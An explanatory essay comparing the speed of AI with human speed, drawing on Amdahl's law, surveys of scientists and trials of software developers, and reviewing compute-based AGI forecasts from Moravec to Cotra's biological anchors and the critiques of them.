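The second figure is out of date, and it was slightly low even at the time, since 50 tokens per second is about 37 words per second, not 20. GPT-5.6 Sol's fastest service produces about 560 words per second, which is 560 times as fast as a person typing one word per second. Computers' lead over people in multiplication is still about 18 million times larger than that.

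The ratio for text also depends on the human speed chosen for comparison. People think faster than they type, and Epoch AI assumes they think at 380 words per minute, or about 6 per second. That cuts Sol's lead from 560 times to about 90 times. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the next few years, assumes 10 words per second. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 500 words per second, or 50 times the speed of human thought. Sol already writes faster than that, but it isn't the kind of superintelligence the scenario describes.

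For longer pieces of work, the ratios tend to be smaller. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes a test of a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments on a computer and writes papers about them. The testers spent about 3.5 hours of their own time on each paper. They estimated that a person would need 10 to 40 hours to write one of the same low quality, so they called the system 3 to 11 times faster. This ratio counts only human hours, not the time the machine ran. The testers also thought an experienced researcher would be reluctant to produce such a paper at all.

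Even if someone knew the ratio for every task, averaging them would give the wrong answer. Suppose a job consists of writing, except for one millionth of the time, which goes to multiplication. Using the ratios above and weighting them by time, the average is

0.000001 × 10,000,000,000 + 0.999999 × 560 ≈ 10,560

But the machine would finish the job only about 560 times faster than the person, because it would spend nearly all of its time writing. Speeding up its multiplication even more would raise the average but wouldn't finish the job noticeably sooner.

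### Amdahl's law

The correct method is to add up the times. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl used this reasoning to argue that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because part of every program has to run one step at a time. If p is the share of the original time that goes to the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

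Suppose 80% of a job becomes 100 times faster:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 100) = 1 / 0.208 ≈ 4.8

Doing 32 hours of a 40-hour week's work 100 times faster cuts those hours to about 19 minutes, but the other 8 hours remain. Doing the same 32 hours of work a million times faster would save only those 19 minutes, and no speedup limited to that work could make the whole week's work more than 5 times faster. Extending the hundredfold speedup to half of the remaining 8 hours would save almost 4 hours and make the whole week's work 9.2 times faster.

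Blekhman applies the same reasoning to research in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. As an example of a better approach, Blekhman cites Capable, a startup that announced a laboratory that can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules uses AI to design drugs. The company also had to speed up the other steps, including making the compounds and testing them on cells and mice.

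Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the job stays the same size. In practice, that part can grow because someone has to check the machine's work, or shrink because the work is good enough to make some later steps unnecessary, and research provides examples of both.

### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If the same work would otherwise have taken 40 hours, they did it about 1.2 times as fast. Most of them put the saved time back into research.

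Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey in which about 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it relied on respondents' own estimates of the time they saved.

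AI may still help these scientists even if their backlog grows. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a month will run ten whether it has 20 ideas or 2,000, but it may get better results by picking the best ten from a longer list. That depends on the quality of the ideas, which the survey didn't measure. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says he suspects that many of them are worth considering. He also expects faster progress in fields where researchers can test ideas on a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that unless science changes how it allocates resources, automating idea generation will just move the backlog to the laboratory.

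Better ideas can reduce the amount of testing. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports using Claude to design proteins that attach to particular targets, a job that has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the setup, 22% to 35% of its designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. To find ten that work, a laboratory would therefore have to test about 29 to 45 of Claude's designs, rather than the usual 67 to 100.

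According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the physical tests still take weeks. Claude's speed reduces design time but can't shorten these tests. Its higher success rate means that laboratories need fewer of them, which, in Amdahl's terms, reduces the part of the work that design speed can't affect.

### A trial with software developers

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a randomized trial they ran for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor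 Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The models could write text far faster than the programmers, yet the programmers took longer when they used them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that typing code had been 30% of the job and AI had reduced that to nothing. For the total time to rise by 19%, the rest of the job would have had to grow by 49% of the original total, through tasks such as writing instructions, waiting for the model and correcting its code. A fast tool can therefore slow a job down if it adds more work than it saves.

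Becker and colleagues warned that the result applied to people who knew their projects very well and used the tools of early 2025. In other studies, AI had sped up simpler tasks. One found a 56% speedup when programmers built a very basic web server, a kind of program that the model had probably seen many times in training.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new developers took 4% less. Both ranges of uncertainty extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

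METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 per hour, which probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. So tasks where AI was ten times faster were the least likely to enter the data.

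Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If someone supervises three agents at once, each task may take as long as before while three times as many get done. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2025 survey of its own staff, employees said AI had raised their productivity by 50%, but more through extra output than through less time on each kind of task. They also said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude.

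Speed can let people finish more work and take on projects that weren't worth the time before, but they still have to choose the projects. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

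### A dog that thinks very fast

Speed may not help at all with a problem that is too hard. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight, but added that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first, which would change its architecture as well as its speed.

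The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his terms, a "speed superintelligence" can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster, while a "quality superintelligence" is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. His definition of speed superintelligence already includes human ability, so the example of a sped-up dog is no objection to it. But the example does mean that speed can't be used to show that a machine has that ability.

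A mind of human quality running 10,000 times faster than a person, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe, could still do extraordinary things, and Gwern thinks AIs could become much faster than people even if they never become much smarter. Bostrom also argued that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so a fast enough mind might design a smarter one. This is plausible for a mind that can already do AI research at a human level, but not for a fast dog, which couldn't begin that research.

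### When more time produces better answers

Defenders of the speed argument can reply that the line between speed and quality isn't sharp. A student who gets three hours for an exam usually does better than one who gets ten minutes. A machine that is 100 times faster can use the time to try 100 approaches and keep the best one. If each attempt has a chance q of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

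1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 99% in 500. But if the chance per attempt is zero, as it is for Vinge's dog, no number of attempts will help.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They gave an AI model a set of real programming problems, each with tests that could confirm a solution. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system had been 43%, so repeated attempts let a weaker model solve more problems than a stronger system had solved with one attempt at each.

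If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved practically all of them within 30 attempts. After 250 attempts, it still hadn't solved 44% of them. Its chance per attempt on most of those must have been very close to zero, so running the model faster wouldn't have helped much.

Someone also has to recognize the right answer. For problems without an automatic check, Brown and colleagues found that the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one, stopped giving better results after a few hundred attempts. This helps explain why AI has advanced further in mathematics than in biology. Hall points out that formal rules are enough to check a proof, whereas testing a prediction about a protein means making the protein in a laboratory and trying it in a living system.

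Longer reasoning also improves answers. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, while o1, which writes out long reasoning first, solved 74% in one attempt. Some of that gain came from o1's additional training, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of time alone. But o1 reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and 93% when a separate scoring program picked from 1,000 answers.

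Greater speed can let a machine do more when it already has some chance of success and good answers are easy to recognize. Newer results suggest that the benefit still varies by task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning helped models much more with text than with pictures. An engineer would need to measure the benefit for each kind of task, because the ratio of speeds alone isn't enough to predict it.

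### Are faster thinkers more intelligent?

Among people, speed and intelligence are somewhat related. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with over 50,000 participants. People who responded faster on simple tests, such as pressing a button when a light came on, tended to have higher intelligence scores. The average correlation was about 0.24 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in speed accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores. The link is stronger on some tests. In a study of 900 Scottish adults by Deary, Der and Ford (2001), the correlation was 0.49 when people had to choose among four buttons.

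On hard problems, the relationship between speed and ability can reverse. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analyzed data from 650 people who had taken a test of pattern puzzles. Those with higher intelligence scores took longer on the difficult puzzles. The researchers also built a computer model of each person's brain. In their simulations, less synchronized activity between brain regions led to premature decisions, and better synchronization led to slower decisions that used more of the evidence.

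These findings don't show that faster machines should be smarter, or that slower ones should be. The people in these studies all had human brains, and their reaction times differed by fractions of a second. A weak trend within that narrow range is not evidence about a system with a different architecture and a speed thousands of times greater. Speed may not even cause the higher scores, since a healthy brain could produce both the speed and the scores.

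Engineers can change a machine's speed without changing anything else. The fast and standard versions of GPT-5.6 Sol run the same model, so with the same number of tokens they should give answers of the same quality. Slowing down a chip wouldn't reproduce what Schirner and colleagues saw, because the chip would do the same computation and finish later, while people who spend longer on a puzzle can do more thinking. Letting a model write more reasoning before it answers is a closer parallel to a person spending longer on a puzzle.

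### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR's time horizon, a well-known measure of AI ability, is expressed as a length of time, so it is easy to mistake for a measure of speed. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They recorded how long skilled people took on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate fell as the human time increased. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the curve gives the model a 50% chance of completing it. The best model in early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

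In a time horizon of one hour, the hour measures how hard the task is, not how long the model works on it, which can vary widely. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. If it wrote them all one after another at 50 tokens per second, it would need between 33 minutes and 5.6 hours. At 750 tokens per second, it would need between 2 and 22 minutes, but its time horizon would be the same.

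The time horizon is much better evidence of ability than a ratio of speeds, because a model can raise its time horizon only by succeeding at tasks it used to fail. But how long a task takes a person is a reliable guide to its difficulty only for some kinds of work. Multiplying two 200-digit numbers by hand takes 40,000 single-digit multiplications, or about 11 hours at one per second, before adding up the results. A cheap computer can do this almost instantly, but that doesn't show it can do programming tasks that take a person 11 hours.

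### How many workers is a data center worth?

Another way to compare machines with people is to convert computing capacity into a number of workers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers," with a 90% chance that the true number lay between 400,000 and 300 million. It divided GPT-5's estimated output of about 19 trillion tokens per day by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day.

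If a person thinks at 380 words per minute for 8 hours, a day of human thought equals about 240,000 tokens. A day can also be measured by the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to do METR tasks that take people 8 hours. Epoch AI combined these two methods and compared the result with a third, used by other researchers, that divides OpenAI's computing power by the brain's.

| What counts as one worker | Number of workers |
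|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens per day, from the speed of human thought | 80 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens per day, from METR's tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, from estimates of the brain | about 100,000 |

The highest of the three estimates for the same company is about 800 times the lowest. Epoch AI writes that the brain method gives a number 500 times smaller than its own, but 100,000 is only 70 times smaller than 7 million. The brain method also assumes minds that work around the clock. Converting them to 8-hour days would triple the number, but the gap would still be very large.

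The method based on METR's tasks is the most informative of the three because it starts from work the model has completed. It also has some outside support. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that half an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip is equivalent to an hour of expert work. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used the equivalent of 480,000 H100s to run its models. At Milkweed's rate, these could do about 23 million hours of work per day, as much as 2.9 million people working 8 hours each.

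All these numbers have grown since then, but how much depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6. If OpenAI's hardware had grown at these rates, 7 million workers would have become 18 million by the first measure and 32 million by the second.

Epoch AI and Milkweed both apply their conversions only to tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI says that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million employees, because people can do many tasks that AI can't do with any amount of computing. A human workforce of 7 million would include people with different skills, such as electricians and nurses. Copies of one model all have the same gaps, so if one copy can't do a task, the others probably can't either.

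The same chips may also support fewer workers when they run a better model. If the model needs ten times as many tokens per task to reach the level of a top expert, the number of workers they can support would fall from 7 million to 700,000.

Counting workers shows how much work can be done in a given time, not how soon a particular task can be finished. AI 2027's million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, could do as much as 50 million people if the work divides into independent pieces. But if each step depends on the one before, work that would take a person a year would take about a week, whether the company ran a million copies or one.

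AI research may be hard to divide in this way, because copies of an AI researcher use computing power that could have gone into experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company should run no copies at all if experiments are the bottleneck and the copies' ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. This seems too pessimistic, since METR attributed most of the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress to the company's use of its own AI.

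## Forecasts made by comparing computers with the brain

Estimating how many people it would take to do a data center's work compares machines with people at one moment. To predict when machines will match people, forecasters usually start with an estimate of the brain's computing power and calculate how long computers will take to reach it.

### From a ratio to a date

If computing power grows by the same factor every year, then

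years to wait = log(power needed ÷ power available) ÷ log(growth per year)

In a 1998 essay, Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. The best supercomputers of the time could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would waste one on work that any person could do. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000. If a supercomputer did 2 million MIPS and cost $20 million, then at the same price per MIPS, $1,000 would buy 100 MIPS, a millionth of the brain estimate. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings of computing power per dollar.

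Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Each rate gives a different date:

| Doubling time | Date of the $1,000 machine | Delay if the brain needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2038 | 6.6 years |
| 18 months | 2028 | 5.0 years |
| 12 months | 2018 | 3.3 years |

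Moravec himself forecast a date in the 2020s. The choice of doubling time changes the date by 20 years, while a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power changes it by three to seven years. The faster computers improve, the less this error matters. If computing power grew tenfold every year, the same error would shift the date by only one year.

### Hardware dates and ability dates

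This calculation predicts when a given amount of hardware will reach a given price. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had also predicted when AI would reach human level. He put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and expected human-level AI when supercomputers reached that speed, in about 2010. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that supercomputers reached it in 2008. Human-level AI did not arrive then, so Moravec's AI forecast was poor even though the hardware forecast behind it was excellent.

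The 1998 essay's forecast was mostly about hardware, and its date may also turn out to be about right. In 2020, a chip that could perform 10^14 operations per second, roughly Moravec's figure for the brain, cost about $10,000. If prices halve every 2.5 years, the same computing power will cost $1,000 in about 2028.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander lists this among predictions of human-level AI in *Biological Anchors* (2022), but the calculation was only about hardware. The date was also too early, since $1,000 bought about 10^13 operations per second at the 2020 price, or 1/2,000 of Kurzweil's figure. Even if that had doubled every year, it would have reached only 1/250 of his figure by 2023.

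Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, gave separate dates for hardware and ability in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from December 2009. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 FLOP/s on the Linpack test by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. Fugaku, the fastest machine in 2020, reached less than half of the speed he expected for that year. LineShine, the fastest in November 2026, would have to be about 45 times faster to reach 10^20.

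Legg thought roughly human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, the date he had been giving for the past ten years. His average date was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would happen between 2018 and 2036. He wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. What he had learned about neuroscience made him hopeful. The brain seemed to use a kind of reinforcement learning that computer scientists already understood, and he guessed that within ten years they would also have programs that could do the job of the cortex.

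He has kept to almost the same date since then. TIME reports that in 2011 he saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of "minimal" artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

How accurate this forecast looks will depend on what counts as human level. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines minimal AGI as a system that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI, which puts his current forecast for the stricter standard in the early 2030s.

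### Cotra's estimate of the cost of training

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a humanlike machine but left out most of the computing needed to train one. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI," meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Alexander goes through the calculation step by step. Cotra started with Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10^16, on the assumption that engineers' designs would be less efficient than evolution's. A neural network of that size would have about 10^15 parameters. Scaling laws then give the computing needed to train it:

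H × 10^30 FLOP

FLOP without "per second" is a total number of operations. H is the horizon, which depends on how long the system has to act before it learns how well it did. Someone playing a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone starting a company may wait ten years. Nobody knows which horizon a humanlike AI would need, so Cotra used three, each a thousand times longer than the last.

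Cotra also made three estimates from other biological processes. A person's childhood and adolescence last about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the brain performs about 10^24 operations in that time. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 living animals and 10^5 FLOP/s per animal, treating every animal as a tiny worm. The last estimate treats the human genome as a model with 750 million parameters and a long horizon. Together these are the six "biological anchors":

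| Anchor | Training needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. The highest anchor is 10^17 times the lowest, so the anchors alone hardly narrow down the answer. The lowest was soon ruled out, because GPT-4 took more than 10^24 operations to train and still couldn't do everything a person can.

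In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make this affordable. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed. Together, these trends would increase effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, about 2.5 times a year after 2025. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

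### Do brains and machines use computation alike?

Yudkowsky thought that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake in a more elaborate form. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argued that they also use computation in very different ways, so a forecaster should learn no more from the brain's FLOP/s than from its wattage. In his view, people take the FLOP/s comparison more seriously only because they know less about how brains and future AI systems use computation.

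In his view, the date when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power can be graphed reliably. The brain shows how much computing power evolution needed, but evolution's methods were quite unlike an engineer's. If evolution's needs were a good guide, he added, the supercomputers of the time should already have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility.

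Alexander illustrates the problem with an imaginary scientist in 1858 who wants to predict the first spaceship. The scientist knows of one thing that travels through space, the moon, and estimates its size at 350 kilometers. The largest ship of the day is about 200 meters long, and ships double in length every 18 years. At that rate, ships will reach the moon's estimated size in 2052. The arithmetic is right, but size wasn't what kept ships out of space.

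Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's model is better for estimating the latest likely date of transformative AI than for predicting the exact date. The model estimates when one expensive method of building it will become affordable, and by then someone will probably have used that method or found a cheaper one. On this reading, it doesn't matter that engineers and evolution work differently, because a better method would only bring the date forward.

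He also answered the comparison with electricity. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if its power use were just approaching the brain's, and if AI were just starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech. He thought all three conditions held for computation. The scientist in Alexander's story had no such evidence, since longer ships weren't getting closer to space.

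Such a bound works only if the expensive route would succeed, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a model with GPT-3's exact design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large it became. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which supports Karnofsky, although their designs and training have also changed. But if 2052 is only a latest date, AI arriving in 2030 or 2045 wouldn't count against the forecasting model. Cotra took a greater risk of being wrong, because her report treated the result as a rough central estimate.

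### Why 2052 came to look too late

By 2026, most people in the debate expected human-level AI well before 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published that February, Alexander tried to explain why. He used John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI data with the assumptions in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on hers.

Cotra and Davidson assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. (Computing power alone happened to grow by a factor of 3.6.) They were close on spending and chip prices, but didn't account for companies training models for longer. Their largest error was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when in Epoch AI's data they became three times as efficient each year. This error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between assumed and actual growth in effective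 compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020. If effective compute grows at a constant rate from there, it reaches Cotra's anchors in these years:

| Training needed (FLOP) | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10^36 | 2043 | 2033 |
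| 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's full model gives later dates than the middle column, partly because it expects budgets to grow more slowly after 2025. At the faster rate, raising the requirement a millionfold, from 10^30 to 10^36, delays the date by only six years. Alexander also found that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

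Crox updated the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data, which on its own moved the forecast date from about 2040 to late 2034. He also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and so reduced the training compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Together, these changes moved the date to 2030. Crox based the lower compute requirement on what AI systems could already do, rather than on a better estimate of the brain's computing power.

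Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a harder problem. Later research suggested that progress is faster on harder problems, because researchers haven't yet used up the easy improvements.

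A blogger known as Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that this part of the forecast relied on a single paper. Alexander had tested the model in 2022, but his test didn't expose the problem. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, but he also assumed smaller budgets and a slower fall in chip prices, and he changed the weights. These changes partly canceled out, and the median moved only from 2052 to 2065. Varying only the rate of algorithmic progress, over a wide range, would have revealed more.

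The rate is still very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, though this measures how little compute later models need to match abilities that earlier ones already had. If algorithms had improved tenfold a year since 2020 instead of threefold, effective compute would have reached 10^33 in 2026. The 2030 date is therefore also sensitive to the rate that made Cotra's forecast wrong.

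Treating algorithmic progress as a multiplier separate from computing power may be a mistake. Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, and that some of it appears only at large scale. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when trained with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. If gains from algorithms depend on scale in this way, slower growth in computing power would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecast that treats the two trends as independent would predict too early a date.

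Chess also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of hardware and software. Alexander quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing, and modern hardware with less than a thousandth. This makes hardware seem far more important, but playing at the 2015 level required better software, because the old programs couldn't make good use of so much computing power.

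### A sound method or lucky timing?

Even if AI reaches human level around 2030 and several of these forecasts look impressive, they will be weak evidence for the method, partly because the forecasters learned from one another. Their agreement therefore counts for less than it would if they had worked separately. In IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, Legg says that a book by Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. Cotra used Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power.

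People may also remember the forecasts that came close and forget the others. In 1999, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself far beyond human level. He has since written that his mistake doesn't mean other people can't do better.

A forecast can also come close because its errors cancel. Moravec left out most of the computing needed for training, which made his date too early. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations to train, which would have taken the $1,000 computer in his forecast over 3,000 years. But he also made his date too late by assuming that nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate a person. Companies now spend billions on AI. If humanlike machines appear in the 2020s, it will be largely because companies paid for far more computing than he thought worthwhile.

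Another explanation is that computing power drives AI progress whether or not the brain is a good basis for comparison. Moravec had evidence of this from his own field. Programs running at 1 MIPS could track a white line, those at 10 MIPS could follow patches of gray, and those at 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs that recognized printed letters relied on hand-coded rules at 10 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

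The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Yudkowsky with a more general argument from the history of AI, over which computing power had grown by many powers of ten and the number of researchers by only a few. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments and makes it worthwhile to use methods that were too slow before. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that no amount of computing would make an early chatbot such as ELIZA perform like GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each method improves with computing only up to a limit, and that new methods matter mostly because they raise that limit.

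If Shulman is right, a forecast based on computing trends can be fairly accurate without any knowledge of the brain. Forecasters use the brain only to set the amount of computing at which they expect human-level AI, and when computing grows fast, a wide range of amounts gives similar dates. An accurate forecast therefore can't show that the brain estimate behind it is correct.

The timing of the forecasts gives a further reason to doubt that comparing computers with the brain made them more accurate. Yudkowsky cites a half-serious rule, Platt's law, that people always predict human-level AI in 30 years. Matthew Barnett checked a collection of past predictions and found a median of 25 years, excluding predictions for dates beyond 2100. If every forecaster had ignored the brain and simply said "in 25 years," and human-level AI arrived in 2028, forecasts from around 2003 would look right, those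 from 1988 too early, and those from 2020 too late. The real record looks much like this. Moravec's 1988 date was too early, the date Legg first gave around 2000 looks close, and Cotra's, which came from by far the most detailed model, looks about 20 years too late.
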